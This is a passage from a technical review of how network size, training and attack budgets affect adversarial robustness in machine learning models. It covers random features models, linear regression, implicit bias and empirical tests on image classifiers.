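A budget of 1 is significant even though the input's length is about √d, or 10 when d = 100. The label depends on the input only through β·x, which has a standard deviation of 1, so an attacker who pushes the input along β can shift β·x by one standard deviation. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, use the same reasoning to argue that a budget need not grow with d to be significant.

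The risk formula shows how little such an attacker leaves to learn. A linear predictor that multiplies the true signal by c has M² = τ² + (1 − c)² and S = c. Choosing the best c for each budget gives:

| Budget (ε) | Noise variance (τ²) | Risk of best linear predictor | Risk of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.499 | 1.5 |
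| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the limit Hassani and Javanmard study, no random features network can beat these linear predictors, because the nonlinear parts of its features only add to M and S. So with a budget of 2, no network of any size could have had a lower risk than the model that predicts zero. With a budget of 1 and noisy labels, no network could have gained even 0.1%.

The curves for large budgets are therefore weak evidence about the effect of network size. They show that adversarial training overfits, but not that a smaller network would have been useful. The noiseless curves for budgets up to 0.5 are much better evidence, because a good model there has at most a quarter of the trivial model's risk, and the best size is still finite.

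### When more data hurts

A large budget also helps explain why adversarially trained models sometimes get worse with more data. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, kept the model fixed, varied the number of training examples and measured the loss on ordinary test inputs.

In one example, each whole-number position along a line has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The attacker can move a point by up to ε in l∞ distance, and the classifier draws a boundary between the classes that can step up or down. If ε is more than 2μ, protecting a positive training example means placing the boundary below −μ at that position, which misclassifies the negative point there. Every new position in the training set adds an error of this kind, so as the data grows, the classifier goes from being right almost everywhere to being wrong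 on half of the points.

Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier whose weights must lie between −W and W. The two classes have averages of μ and −μ in each coordinate, and the loss is also linear. Min and colleagues report three patterns as the training set grows:

- With a weak attacker, the loss on ordinary inputs falls steadily.
- With a budget slightly below μ, it falls, rises and falls again.
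- With a budget of μ or more, it eventually rises for good.

The second pattern depends on what seems to be an algebraic mistake. If u is the average of label times input in one coordinate, the paper's formula says that adversarial training sets the weight on that coordinate to W × sign(u − ε sign(u)). When u = 0.5 and ε = 1, this weight is −W and its adversarial loss is 1.5W, even though a weight of zero is allowed and has a loss of zero. With the corrected weight, the loss on ordinary inputs falls steadily for every budget below μ, so the theorem no longer predicts double descent. A separate simulation, which counts classification errors, does show a rise followed by a fall for budgets between about 0.7 and 1 when μ = 1.

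The third pattern still appears after the correction. If μ = 1, the standard deviation of each class is 2 and ε = 1.5, the average weight is about 0.30W with four training examples and 0.006W with a hundred. More examples give stronger evidence that the attacker can overwhelm the signal, so training drives the weight to zero and the classifier stops using the input.

Min and colleagues found similar rises in simulations of support vector machines and one-dimensional linear regression. In both cases, more data brings the model closer to the best defence against the attack, and that defence does badly on ordinary inputs. This makes adversarial training less useful, but Hassani and Javanmard describe a different problem, in which a larger network does worse under the attack itself.

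### Why this does not contradict the law of robustness

Under the law of robustness, a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data both exactly and smoothly, but Hassani and Javanmard find that many parameters can make adversarial training less effective. They argue that the two results are compatible because the law applies only to models that fit their training data closely, which a robust model need not do.

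They argue that, for inputs of length 1, only attacks of size about 1/√d are worth studying, because much larger ones would defeat any classifier. By the law, an exact fit to noisy labels on these inputs has a slope of at least order √(nd/N). Multiplying the slope by the size of the attack gives possible damage of order √(n/N). A model that fits its data exactly can keep this damage small only if N is at least comparable with n, and they analyse models in this range.

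Within that range, they see no clear reason to fit the training data exactly. Adversarial training must balance the error at each training point against the error at all the points an attacker could reach from it. A network with fewer parameters may miss some training labels but have a gentler slope, and so do better overall.

A result for linear models supports the idea that adversarial training discourages an exact fit. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that adversarial training by gradient descent behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty that adapts during training. If training converges, it ends at the solution of a ridge regression. But each step in the analysis uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

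The explanation is consistent with both theorems, though Hassani and Javanmard do not test it directly. They plot only adversarial risk, not the slopes and training errors that would show whether smaller networks do better because they are flatter.

### Learned features, penalties and real images

Networks used in practice learn their features, whereas the random features model can only reweight fixed features. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study two-layer networks that learn features, on data whose labels depend on only a few directions in the input. They first use ordinary training to find those directions, then use adversarial training to adjust only the second layer.

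They prove that this procedure comes as close as desired to the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Once it has found the directions, the number of examples and neurons it needs does not depend on d. The theorem sets a minimum width but no maximum, so extra neurons do no harm.

The better result may come not only from learning the features but also from the theorem's limit on the length of the second-layer weight vector, which tightens as the network widens. Hassani and Javanmard do not penalize the length of the weight vector. A ridge penalty can remove the ordinary double-descent peak and reduce error under attack, so the harm from extra parameters might shrink or disappear if each network had the best penalty for its size.

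Learning the features does not guarantee success either. In one experiment, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trained networks with 100 neurons and 100 inputs against attacks with a budget of 1. Adversarial training of both layers from random weights did considerably worse than adversarial training that started from the correct direction. The researchers suggest that attacks during training can stop the first layer from finding the few directions that matter. They did not vary the width, so the experiment does not show whether the problem is worse in wider networks.

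Experiments on images have also led some researchers to doubt that extra features do harm. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained random features classifiers with 10,000 to 60,000 features on pictures of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. When they drew the random weights from a normal distribution, robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features. They conclude that Hassani and Javanmard's result may not hold in practice, and suggest that it is too pessimistic because it assumes equal variation in every direction.

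That assumption is unrealistic for images, but the experiments do not test the theorem. Yadav and colleagues trained these classifiers without attacks and with a ridge penalty, while the theorem is about adversarial training without a penalty. The standard versions of these datasets have 60,000 training images each. If they used all of them, their largest classifiers only just reached N = n, and the predicted harm often begins beyond that point.

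Their results also varied with the type of feature. When they drew the weights from a distribution with more extreme values and trained with squared error, robust accuracy changed erratically as they added features. Gradient-based attacks also overestimated the robustness of classifiers with such weights. In one test on Japanese characters, with 50,000 features and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, accuracy was 84.6% under PGD but only 30.1% under an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the model's outputs at nearby inputs.

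## The view that size has no fixed effect

The arguments so far all depend on assumptions about how the extra parameters enter the model, what training does with them and how far an attacker can move an input. On this view, changing those assumptions can remove or reverse the effect of size. Linear regression is the clearest example, because changing only how far the attacker can move an input can determine whether larger models are safer.

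### The length of the weight vector

Take the regression used earlier to explain double descent, with n examples, p independent inputs of variance 1, noise of variance σ² and true weights β. An l2 attack of size ε raises the model's error by ε times the length of its weight vector. The expected squared length is:

- for p up to n − 2: |β|² + σ²p/(n − p − 1)
- for p from n + 2 upwards: |β|²(n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1)

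The σ² terms also appear in the formulas for test error. Because every input has variance 1, a mistake in a weight adds its square to the test error and, on average, to the squared length of the weight vector. The signal terms differ because, above the threshold, the shortest exact fit keeps only a fraction n/p of the squared length of β. The part it keeps makes the weight vector longer, while the part it loses raises test error.

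With n = 100 and both σ² and |β|² equal to 1, the formulas give:

| Weights (p) | Squared length | Squared length × p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 90 | 11 | 990 |
| 110 | 12 | 1,322 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 302 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 211 |

The middle column shows how the damage from an attacker with a fixed l2 budget changes with the number of weights. It peaks at the threshold and then falls. The squared length averages at least 1 below the threshold and less than 1 from about 263 weights onwards, so the largest models are the safest by this measure.

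A short weight vector limits the damage from an attack, but the model may have been inaccurate to begin with. Ribeiro and Schön show that adversarial risk is always between one and two times the ordinary squared error plus ε²D(w)², where D(w) is the dual norm of the weights, so both parts matter. The risk formula that Hassani and Javanmard used gives these approximate values:

| Model | Risk at ε = 0.1 | Risk at ε = 1 |
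|---|---|---|
| 10 weights | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 weights | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Always predicts zero | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The small model does better than the large one against a weak attacker but worse against a strong one. However, wherever the large model does better, a model that ignores its inputs would outperform both. Ribeiro and Schön found the same reversal in simulations with 300 examples and ε = 2, where models past the threshold could have lower adversarial risk than any below it. The large models in this example resist attack mainly because they have learned so little. With the simulation settings (|β|² = 2 and σ² = 1), always predicting zero has a risk of 3, and the formulas give every fitted model a higher risk.

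### When the budget grows with the input

An input with p entries typically has length √p, so a fixed budget is a smaller fraction of that length as p grows. If an attacker can instead change the input by 1% of its length, the budget is proportional to √p, and the squared damage is proportional to the last column of the first table.

That column also peaks near the threshold, but past the peak it falls only to 211 at 1,000 weights and never drops below 200. The value of 211 is higher than for any model with up to 67 weights, though lower than for models just below the threshold. By squared length, a model with 10 weights was about five times as sensitive as the largest one, but in this column it is about nineteen times less sensitive.

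Researchers can effectively enlarge the attacker's budget without mentioning the attacker, by rescaling the inputs. If they divide every input by ten and multiply every weight by ten, the predictions stay the same, but an attack of fixed size has ten times the effect. Ribeiro and Schön prove that shrinking the inputs this way is equivalent to enlarging the budget. Rescaling inputs so that their length stays constant as p grows therefore gives the attacker a budget that grows as √p.

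It also changes the effect of more data. For very large p, the last column approaches n(|β|² + σ²), which is 200 with 100 examples and 2,000 with 1,000. The increase comes partly from fitting more noise and partly from recovering more of the true signal, which any useful model must respond to.

Both ways of setting the budget are valid, since they describe different attackers. The choice arises only because each new parameter in this regression comes with a new input.

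### One signal spread over many inputs

The choice between l2 and l∞ attacks has a similar effect. An attacker who may change each of an input's p entries by ε can move the input by ε√p in l2 distance, so a fixed l∞ budget allows larger l2 movements as p grows. In simulations without label noise, Ribeiro and Schön found that the absolute weights of the shortest exact fit summed to about 0.8√n times the length of β for any p, even though the weight vector gets shorter as the model grows. They could not prove that the sum stays at this level and state it as a conjecture.

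Redundant inputs make the contrast easy to calculate. Suppose that each of m inputs equals the right answer plus its own noise of variance 1, and that the model averages them. Every weight is 1/m, and the squared test error is 1/m. The weight vector has length 1/√m, while the absolute weights always sum to 1. The earlier example, in which every weight was 1/√m, is the same model with its inputs divided by √m. An attack with ε = 0.1 adds this much to the absolute error:

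| Size of each input | Attack | 100 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | l2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Unchanged | l∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Divided by √m | l2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Divided by √m | l∞ | 1 | 10 |

Dividing the inputs by √m does not change the predictions, but it removes the benefit of extra inputs under l2 attack and makes them harmful under l∞ attack. Ribeiro and Schön point out that several influential arguments that high-dimensional models are fragile use the combination in the last row, often implicitly.

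They also tested the hidden-variable case described earlier, in which large models are more accurate, using 20 hidden variables and 200 training examples. Past the threshold, adding inputs kept reducing the error under l2 attack too, until it was lower than for any small model. Under l∞ attack, the error rose steadily when the researchers kept the l2 length of the inputs constant, and stayed about level when they kept the typical size of the largest entry constant.

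Training can prevent the rise, depending on what it penalises. Ridge regression, which penalises the l2 length of the weights, did not stop the sum of the absolute weights from growing as inputs were added, however strong the penalty. Lasso, which penalises that sum directly, stopped this growth, as did adversarial training against l∞ attacks. Adversarial training against l2 attacks behaved like ridge regression when the attack budget was small and set every weight to zero when it was large.

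The best size can also depend on the amount of training data. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses adversarially trained linear classifiers with well-tuned settings. More data always helped, but no single degree of overparameterisation was best for every amount of data. The paper suggests that differences between regimes may explain some of the contradictory findings about size.

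### Width, depth and starting weights

Making a neural network wider or deeper adds parameters without adding inputs. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) aim to reconcile the law of robustness with findings that overparameterisation reduces robustness. They treat width and depth separately, and find that the effect of depth depends on the size of the initial weights.

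Their measure, perturbation stability, is the average estimated change in a network's output when each input is moved to a random point within distance ε. They estimate the change from the network's slope at the original input and average over inputs, random moves and starting weights. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable network. For a network with one output, the measure is proportional to the average slope at real inputs. It does not measure the effect of a move in the worst direction. With 784 pixels, a move straight along the slope changes the output about 35 times as much as the average random move.

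Most of their theory concerns the kernel regime, in which training barely changes the weights. For a network with L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs, they show that stability divided by ε is at most, up to a constant factor,

√(L³m/d) × exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

This is for He initialisation, a common choice in which each starting weight has a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. For digit images, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the expression gives:

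| Width (m) | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| 512 | 0.12 | 15 |
| 16,384 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

As the width m grows, the bound rises, peaks at m = L³/2, where L is the depth, and then settles at a constant. Greater depth raises the bound, except in very wide networks. In those networks, the bound is much tighter than one that Huang and colleagues derived in 2021, which keeps growing with the square root of width. The older bound doesn't establish that wide networks are fragile, though it seemed to, because an upper bound can grow while the quantity it limits stays small.

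Zhu and colleagues describe the rise and fall as a change from underparameterised to overparameterised networks. But the peak in their bound cannot mark the interpolation threshold, because the bound does not depend on the number of training examples or the noise in their labels. For a two-layer network, the peak would occur at a width of 4, whatever the data.

The experiments support the pattern better than the bound does. The researchers trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. With He initialisation, the measure rose and then fell with width at every depth. This happened even in two-layer networks, although the formula, taken literally, would put their peak below the narrowest width tested. Deeper networks were less stable.

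LeCun initialisation, which halves the variance of the starting weights, reversed the effect of depth. Each extra layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so with ten layers the term √(o/d) shrinks to a sixteenth of its two-layer value. Deeper networks were also more stable in the experiments. This stability may be a poor guide to how easy they are to fool, because the differences between class scores shrink along with the slope. A ReLU layer discards about half of the signal's energy, and LeCun initialisation does not make up for the loss. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this initialisation also makes deep networks hard to train.

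They also started two-layer networks from much smaller weights, so that training changed the weights a great deal. These networks were more stable than those in the kernel regime, and their stability improved with width without an initial decline. A theorem gives a bound that falls with width in this setting, but it covers only the early part of training and requires the width to be far greater than the square of the number of examples, which for MNIST would mean billions of units.

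If the slope is close to zero, the theorem can also be read, less reassuringly, as describing a network that has hardly begun to learn. These networks have no bias terms and their inputs have length 1, so the output can never exceed the slope and must also be close to zero.

The number of training passes affects robustness as well. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives bounds that link the robustness of a broad family of networks to their starting weights, whose influence fades as training goes on. More passes improved performance on clean inputs but made the networks less robust.

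### Robust networks that training does not find

These results concern slopes, and don't establish whether training will make a large network robust when it could be. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that training may not do so, even when the labels are correct and the classes are far apart.

The data form k clusters in d dimensions. The centre of each cluster is √d from the origin, the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all examples in a cluster share one of two labels. A two-layer ReLU network can classify such data robustly by giving each cluster its own neuron, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for all other clusters. Only one neuron is then active near any input, so an attacker has only one direction to exploit and must move the input by more than √d/8 to change the answer. This construction works at any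 width of at least k.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further gradient training on a standard classification loss makes its weights grow without limit while their direction converges. Earlier proofs showed that, when the training steps are infinitely small, this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every network that meets these conditions has low test error but can be fooled by a perturbation of order √(d/k), provided each class contains a fixed share of the clusters.

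A linear classifier that adds up the evidence from all the clusters shows where √(d/k) comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 25 perpendicular clusters, so that each centre is 100 from the origin:

1. The classifier's weights are the sum of the 25 centres, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1) and divided by 10,000. Its output at each centre is then 1 or −1, as it should be.
2. An attacker moves the input a small step of length 4 against each of the 25 terms in that sum. Each step changes the output by only 0.04, but together they change it by 1, which brings it to zero.
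3. Because the steps are perpendicular, their total length is 4 × √25, or 20.

The construction used by Frei and colleagues has one neuron per cluster. Its output is 2 or −2 at each cluster's centre and its slope is 0.04, so an attacker needs to move the input by 50. This distance stays the same as the number of clusters grows, while the distance needed to fool the linear classifier shrinks. The trained networks are not linear, but the proof shows that they too respond to the directions of all the clusters at once.

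The preference for small weights helps explain why. If a network without bias terms uses one neuron for all the clusters in a class, the squared length of its parameters grows as the square root of the number of clusters. If it uses a separate neuron for each cluster, the squared length grows in proportion to that number. Sharing a neuron therefore keeps the weights smaller, and nothing in the training loss favors a network that takes a larger perturbation to fool.

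The theorem holds at every width, so widening the network cannot make it as robust as the data allow. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which leaves open whether training finds the smooth fits that a large model allows. The theorem also does not show that wide networks are less robust than narrow ones. It sets the same upper limit on robustness at every width, and robustness could still vary below that limit.

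A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, fools a trained network on nearly all inputs. The same perturbation works on every network that training might reach, whatever its width, so an attacker could compute it on a small network and use it against a large one.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had proved a similar result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), but only for attacks on the training examples and only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The later proof covers new inputs and much larger training sets. It still assumes a two-layer network, unlimited training time and few enough clusters that a linear classifier could separate the classes.

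### Same size, different robustness

If training makes these networks fragile, changing the training should help even at the same size. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests this by changing the labels. It proves that ordinary gradient descent, with a limited number of steps and small starting weights, turns each neuron into an average of the cluster centres in its class. The resulting network fails against perturbations of order √(d/k), where d is the input dimension and k is the number of clusters. If the labels instead say which cluster each example belongs to, the neurons learn separate clusters and the network withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible. The proofs need d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is about ten billion for ten clusters.

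The experiments used far fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. The researchers scored both networks only on whether they chose the right group. Under l2 attacks with PGD, the network trained on ten labels was more accurate. The same was true on MNIST, where the groups were odd and even digits. Apart from the output layer, the networks were the same size.

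Changing the activation function can also make a network robust. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), by Min and Vidal, replaces ReLU with a polynomial version for the same kind of clustered data. Neurons then tend to align with individual clusters, and the trained network withstands any attack up to a fixed size.

Even when training approaches the most robust network, it may take impractically long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. They prove that gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only as 1/ln(t) for almost all starting weights. Halving the distance requires squaring the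 number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

The boundary converges slowly because its position is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows only as ln(t). Longer training did harm in the experiments with noisy labels, but it helps here because both labels are correct. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, but they prove the result only for two neurons.

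## What tests on normally trained image networks measure

Tests on image networks trained without attacks have mostly found that larger ones are harder to fool. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, paying particular attention to whether the attacks worked. They built fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10, each in ten widths. They attacked each network with PGD on 1,000 test images, using several perturbation budgets, and recorded the share it misclassified.

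In all three cases, larger networks made fewer errors under attack, even where extra parameters had stopped improving accuracy on unaltered images. The main tests limited the attacker's l2 distance, and further tests with an l∞ limit supported this conclusion. The limits were small. The largest on CIFAR-10 was an l2 distance of 0.3, which would change each of a photograph's 3,072 values by about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly.

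Gupta and colleagues suspected that faulty attacks explained why earlier studies disagreed about size.

### How an attack can fail

A failed attack makes a network look more robust than it is. This may not change how networks rank if attacks fail equally often at every size, but if they fail more often on large networks, robustness can appear to increase with size when it doesn't.

Confidence can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and the correct score leads by m. The usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the input is the gradient of m multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m). This multiplier is about 0.00005 in size when the lead is 10, and about two billionths when the lead is 20. PGD in its l∞ form uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't weaken the attack. But if the lead is large enough, the computer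 rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a hundred could cause this without changing any of its answers or making it harder to fool.

An attack can also be too short to use its full budget, which would make the PGD results of Gupta and colleagues hard to trust on their own. They describe PGD with 100 steps of size 0.001. If each step changes every pixel by 0.001, as in their pseudocode, a digit image can move at most 2.8 in l2 distance, slightly less than the largest budget of 3 that they list for convolutional networks. If 0.001 is instead the l2 length of the whole step, the image can move only 0.1, and the attack would leave most of the budgets largely unused.

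They therefore repeated the tests with AutoAttack, a package that Croce and Hein released in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) connects its popularity to a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which tells researchers to adapt attacks to the model, use several different kinds and check that they have converged. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One of them climbs a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying every score by the same number has no effect on it.
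- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the nearest point at which the answer changes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

The trend under AutoAttack matched the trend under PGD. Gupta and colleagues also used a program to check for six known signs of failure in gradient-based attacks and found none. Known attack failures therefore don't explain the larger networks' advantage in these tests or the disagreement in the literature. Part of that disagreement may arise because many of the opposing studies trained their networks against attacks.

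*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) shows how a failed attack can mislead. A small network is first trained to reproduce an image, and the classifier then takes that network's weights as its input. An attacker who changes a pixel has to work out how the change will affect the fitted weights. On digits and pictures of clothing, these classifiers resisted nearly every attack, and only AutoAttack with the largest budget did damage comparable to that seen in ordinary classifiers. The paper concludes that the classifiers probably look robust because the fitting step obscures the gradients.

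A very strong attack can also hide differences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. This leaves little room for a large model to do better than a small one, so the paper relies mainly on the one-step attack and PGD. But two of the changes it tested improved robustness only under these weaker attacks, not under AutoAttack, and the gains were not statistically significant. For comparing sizes, a strong attack with a small budget is better than a weak attack with a large one.

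Some of the widest comparisons of size involve no search for a worst case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits this line to models ranging from ResNet50 to the much larger DINOv2-G, where x is the number of parameters:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(x)

The line falls from about 42% at 25 million parameters to 21% at a billion, or 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. However, these percentages are averages over random perturbations, masks and collections of corrupted or redrawn pictures. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. If the network were linear, a random change to them would shift its output about 500 times less than the worst change of the same l2 length. The models also differ in architecture and training method. The paper presents the trend as a basic defensive advantage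 of size, but it is better evidence about accidental damage than about attackers who search for weaknesses.

### Accuracy before the attack and survival under it

Even with a reliable attack, there is a choice about what to count. Robust accuracy is the product of two quantities:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × survival

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy (accuracy before the attack) multiplied by survival (one minus the attack success rate). A network with higher clean accuracy can therefore have higher robust accuracy than another network even if the attack overturns a larger share of its correct answers.

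Survival has a flaw of its own, because two networks may be defending different sets of images. The extra images that a more accurate network gets right are likely to be difficult ones, close to a boundary between classes. With 100 test images, a small and a large network might compare like this:

| Network and images | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 80 | 40 | 50% |
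| Large network, same 80 images | 80 | 42 | 53% |
| Large network, 15 harder images | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Large network, all images | 95 | 43 | 45% |

Here the large network's survival rate is at least as high as the small one's on every group of images they share, but its overall survival rate is lower. So the fairest way to test whether size makes answers harder to overturn is to compare survival rates on images that both networks classify correctly.

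Gupta and colleagues summarise each network by the area under its curve of error against attack budget. This area includes errors the network makes without an attack, so a network can improve its score just by being more accurate on clean images. But they also found larger networks more robust where clean accuracy had levelled off. If two networks get nearly the same share of images right before an attack, a difference in robust accuracy has to come from survival, and there are few extra hard images to distort it. Their result therefore probably holds for survival too, at least among the wider networks.

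For a single attack, Borji's method of dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the exact survival rate, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. But Borji's summary chart averages clean and robust accuracy before dividing. This gives every network the same credit for unattacked images, so the weaker trend that remains after the division understates differences in survival. Borji averaged results over five training runs per network, which reduces the effect of chance. But the 26 networks belong to five families with different filter sizes and pooling, so some of the differences may come from architecture.

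### Whether the largest networks fit their data exactly

The largest networks tested by Gupta and colleagues may not be in the interpolation regime, although the researchers describe their networks as ranging from underparameterised to overparameterised. They used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and kept the version of each network that did best on a separate validation set. Either practice can prevent a network from fitting its training data exactly, and the paper does not report training errors.

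The wide networks very likely had the capacity to fit their training data. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, networks with a single hidden layer reached nearly zero training error on 4,000 digits with about 15 hidden units, or roughly 12,000 parameters. That is less than a third of the 40,000 that the rule of thumb gives. Fewer are enough because a classifier only has to put the right class first, which is easier than matching ten numbers per image. With correct labels, test error kept falling as these networks passed the threshold, so we cannot tell from the smooth curve of clean accuracy that Gupta and colleagues found whether their networks passed it too.

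Keeping the checkpoint that does best on validation data could also hide harm from fitting the training data exactly, because it would discard most of the rise in error under attack that Peng and Yang saw late in their network's training. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues are therefore good evidence that extra parameters help in networks trained with ordinary precautions, but they do not test whether fitting noisy labels exactly makes a network vulnerable.

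Von Berg and colleagues found that stability rose with width. Their experiments came closer to testing the interpolation regime, since every network had to fit nearly all its training images. But they added no wrong labels, and their training rule excluded networks too small to fit the data.

### Two ways to bound the slope

Gupta and colleagues also estimated upper and lower bounds on each network's Lipschitz constant. The upper bound did not track robustness, which is not very surprising because such bounds can be far above the true constant. A standard upper bound is found by taking the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these factors together. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch an input tenfold, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together leave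 every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured slope on both sides of the interpolation threshold. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels wrong and no explicit regularisation such as weight decay. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input, so they could estimate its steepest local slope at each training image. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared slope. It is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant because the steepest slope anywhere must be at least as large as this average.

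The measure rose with width up to the threshold and then fell, much as test error did. On CIFAR-100 this happened with the original labels. The slope at test images and at random noise also peaked near the threshold, so the wide networks were smooth beyond the images they had fitted. Even the product bound peaked near the threshold and then fell. It behaved differently in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, perhaps because they penalised large weights and stopped at the best checkpoint.

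Changes during training suggest why width helps. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, networks near the threshold took a long time to fit the last training examples, and their slopes kept rising while they did. Much wider networks fitted all the examples early, and their slopes then rose only slowly. Most of their layers also ended up closer to their starting weights, relative to the size of those weights. Prolonged training may therefore do the most harm near the threshold.

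Gamba and colleagues connect these observations with a simple inequality. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, so moving the input has the same effect on the rest of the network as some change in W. If W stretches inputs by at most a factor of ‖W‖, moving x by a distance δ has the same effect as changing the weights by no more than ‖W‖δ/|x|. It follows that

slope with respect to the input ≤ (‖W‖/|x|) × slope with respect to the first layer's weights

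For example, if ‖W‖ is 2 and the input has length 10, a network whose output changes by at most 5 per unit change in its first-layer weights has an input slope of at most 1. Training that ends at weights where small changes make little difference therefore also limits sensitivity to the input. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also peaked near the threshold, but they do not prove that this mechanism causes the fall in slope.

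### Around correct and incorrect labels

A lower slope makes an attack harder only if the network's lead does not shrink with it, and Gamba and colleagues did not run any attacks. An earlier paper, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022), measured how training loss and accuracy change as an image is altered. The researchers removed more and more fine detail from copies of each training image, then averaged the network's behaviour along paths through these copies.

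On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, convolutional networks reached the interpolation threshold at a base width of 15. The slope and curvature of the loss peaked there, then fell quickly as width increased. Wider networks predicted the training label with high confidence over a larger region around each image. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, and in ResNet18s trained with data augmentation.

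The slope of the loss at a training image is the weakest part of this evidence. It can approach zero because the network is very confident, even when the boundary is near, as can happen when an attack fails. Averaging over larger regions helps, since the loss would rise if the answer changed nearby. But the altered copies are chosen at random, and Gamba and colleagues say that such sampling is unlikely to find the directions an attacker would use. Distances to the edge of a class region give similar evidence. In ResNet18s, they grow with width past the threshold, with or without wrong labels, but they are also measured in random directions.

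The widest networks gave the wrong label smoothly over a large region around a mislabelled image, rather than fitting it with a narrow spike, as a high-degree polynomial can, and leaving the answers around it correct. This complicates the case for larger networks. To see the effect on new images, Gamba and colleagues picked 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and corrupted 80% of their training labels. Test error on the untouched classes still showed double descent, but on the corrupted classes the second descent disappeared. When they made every CIFAR-10 label wrong, networks past the threshold again became smoother as they got wider, though they were no better than chance on new images.

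Beyond the threshold, a larger network can be less steep but also have a larger region around each mislabelled image for an attacker to target. The first effect could well dominate when few labels are wrong, but might not when many are. Sanyal and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in their attack experiments, while Gupta and colleagues varied network size but added no wrong labels. Few if any published tests do both, training networks to the end at closely spaced widths on either side of the threshold and then running a strong attack on each.

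## Whether size still helps once image networks are trained against attacks

In experiments that vary both size and training time, larger adversarially trained networks usually end up more robust, although the gains shrink as the networks grow. Training past a certain point makes networks of every size less robust.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against PGD, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The network had a width factor of 10, meaning 10 times as many filters in every layer as the ResNet it was based on. After 100 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth. Robust error on test images soon dropped to 43.2%, but it climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, at pass 200. They call this robust overfitting, because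 robust error on the training images kept falling while the test error rose.

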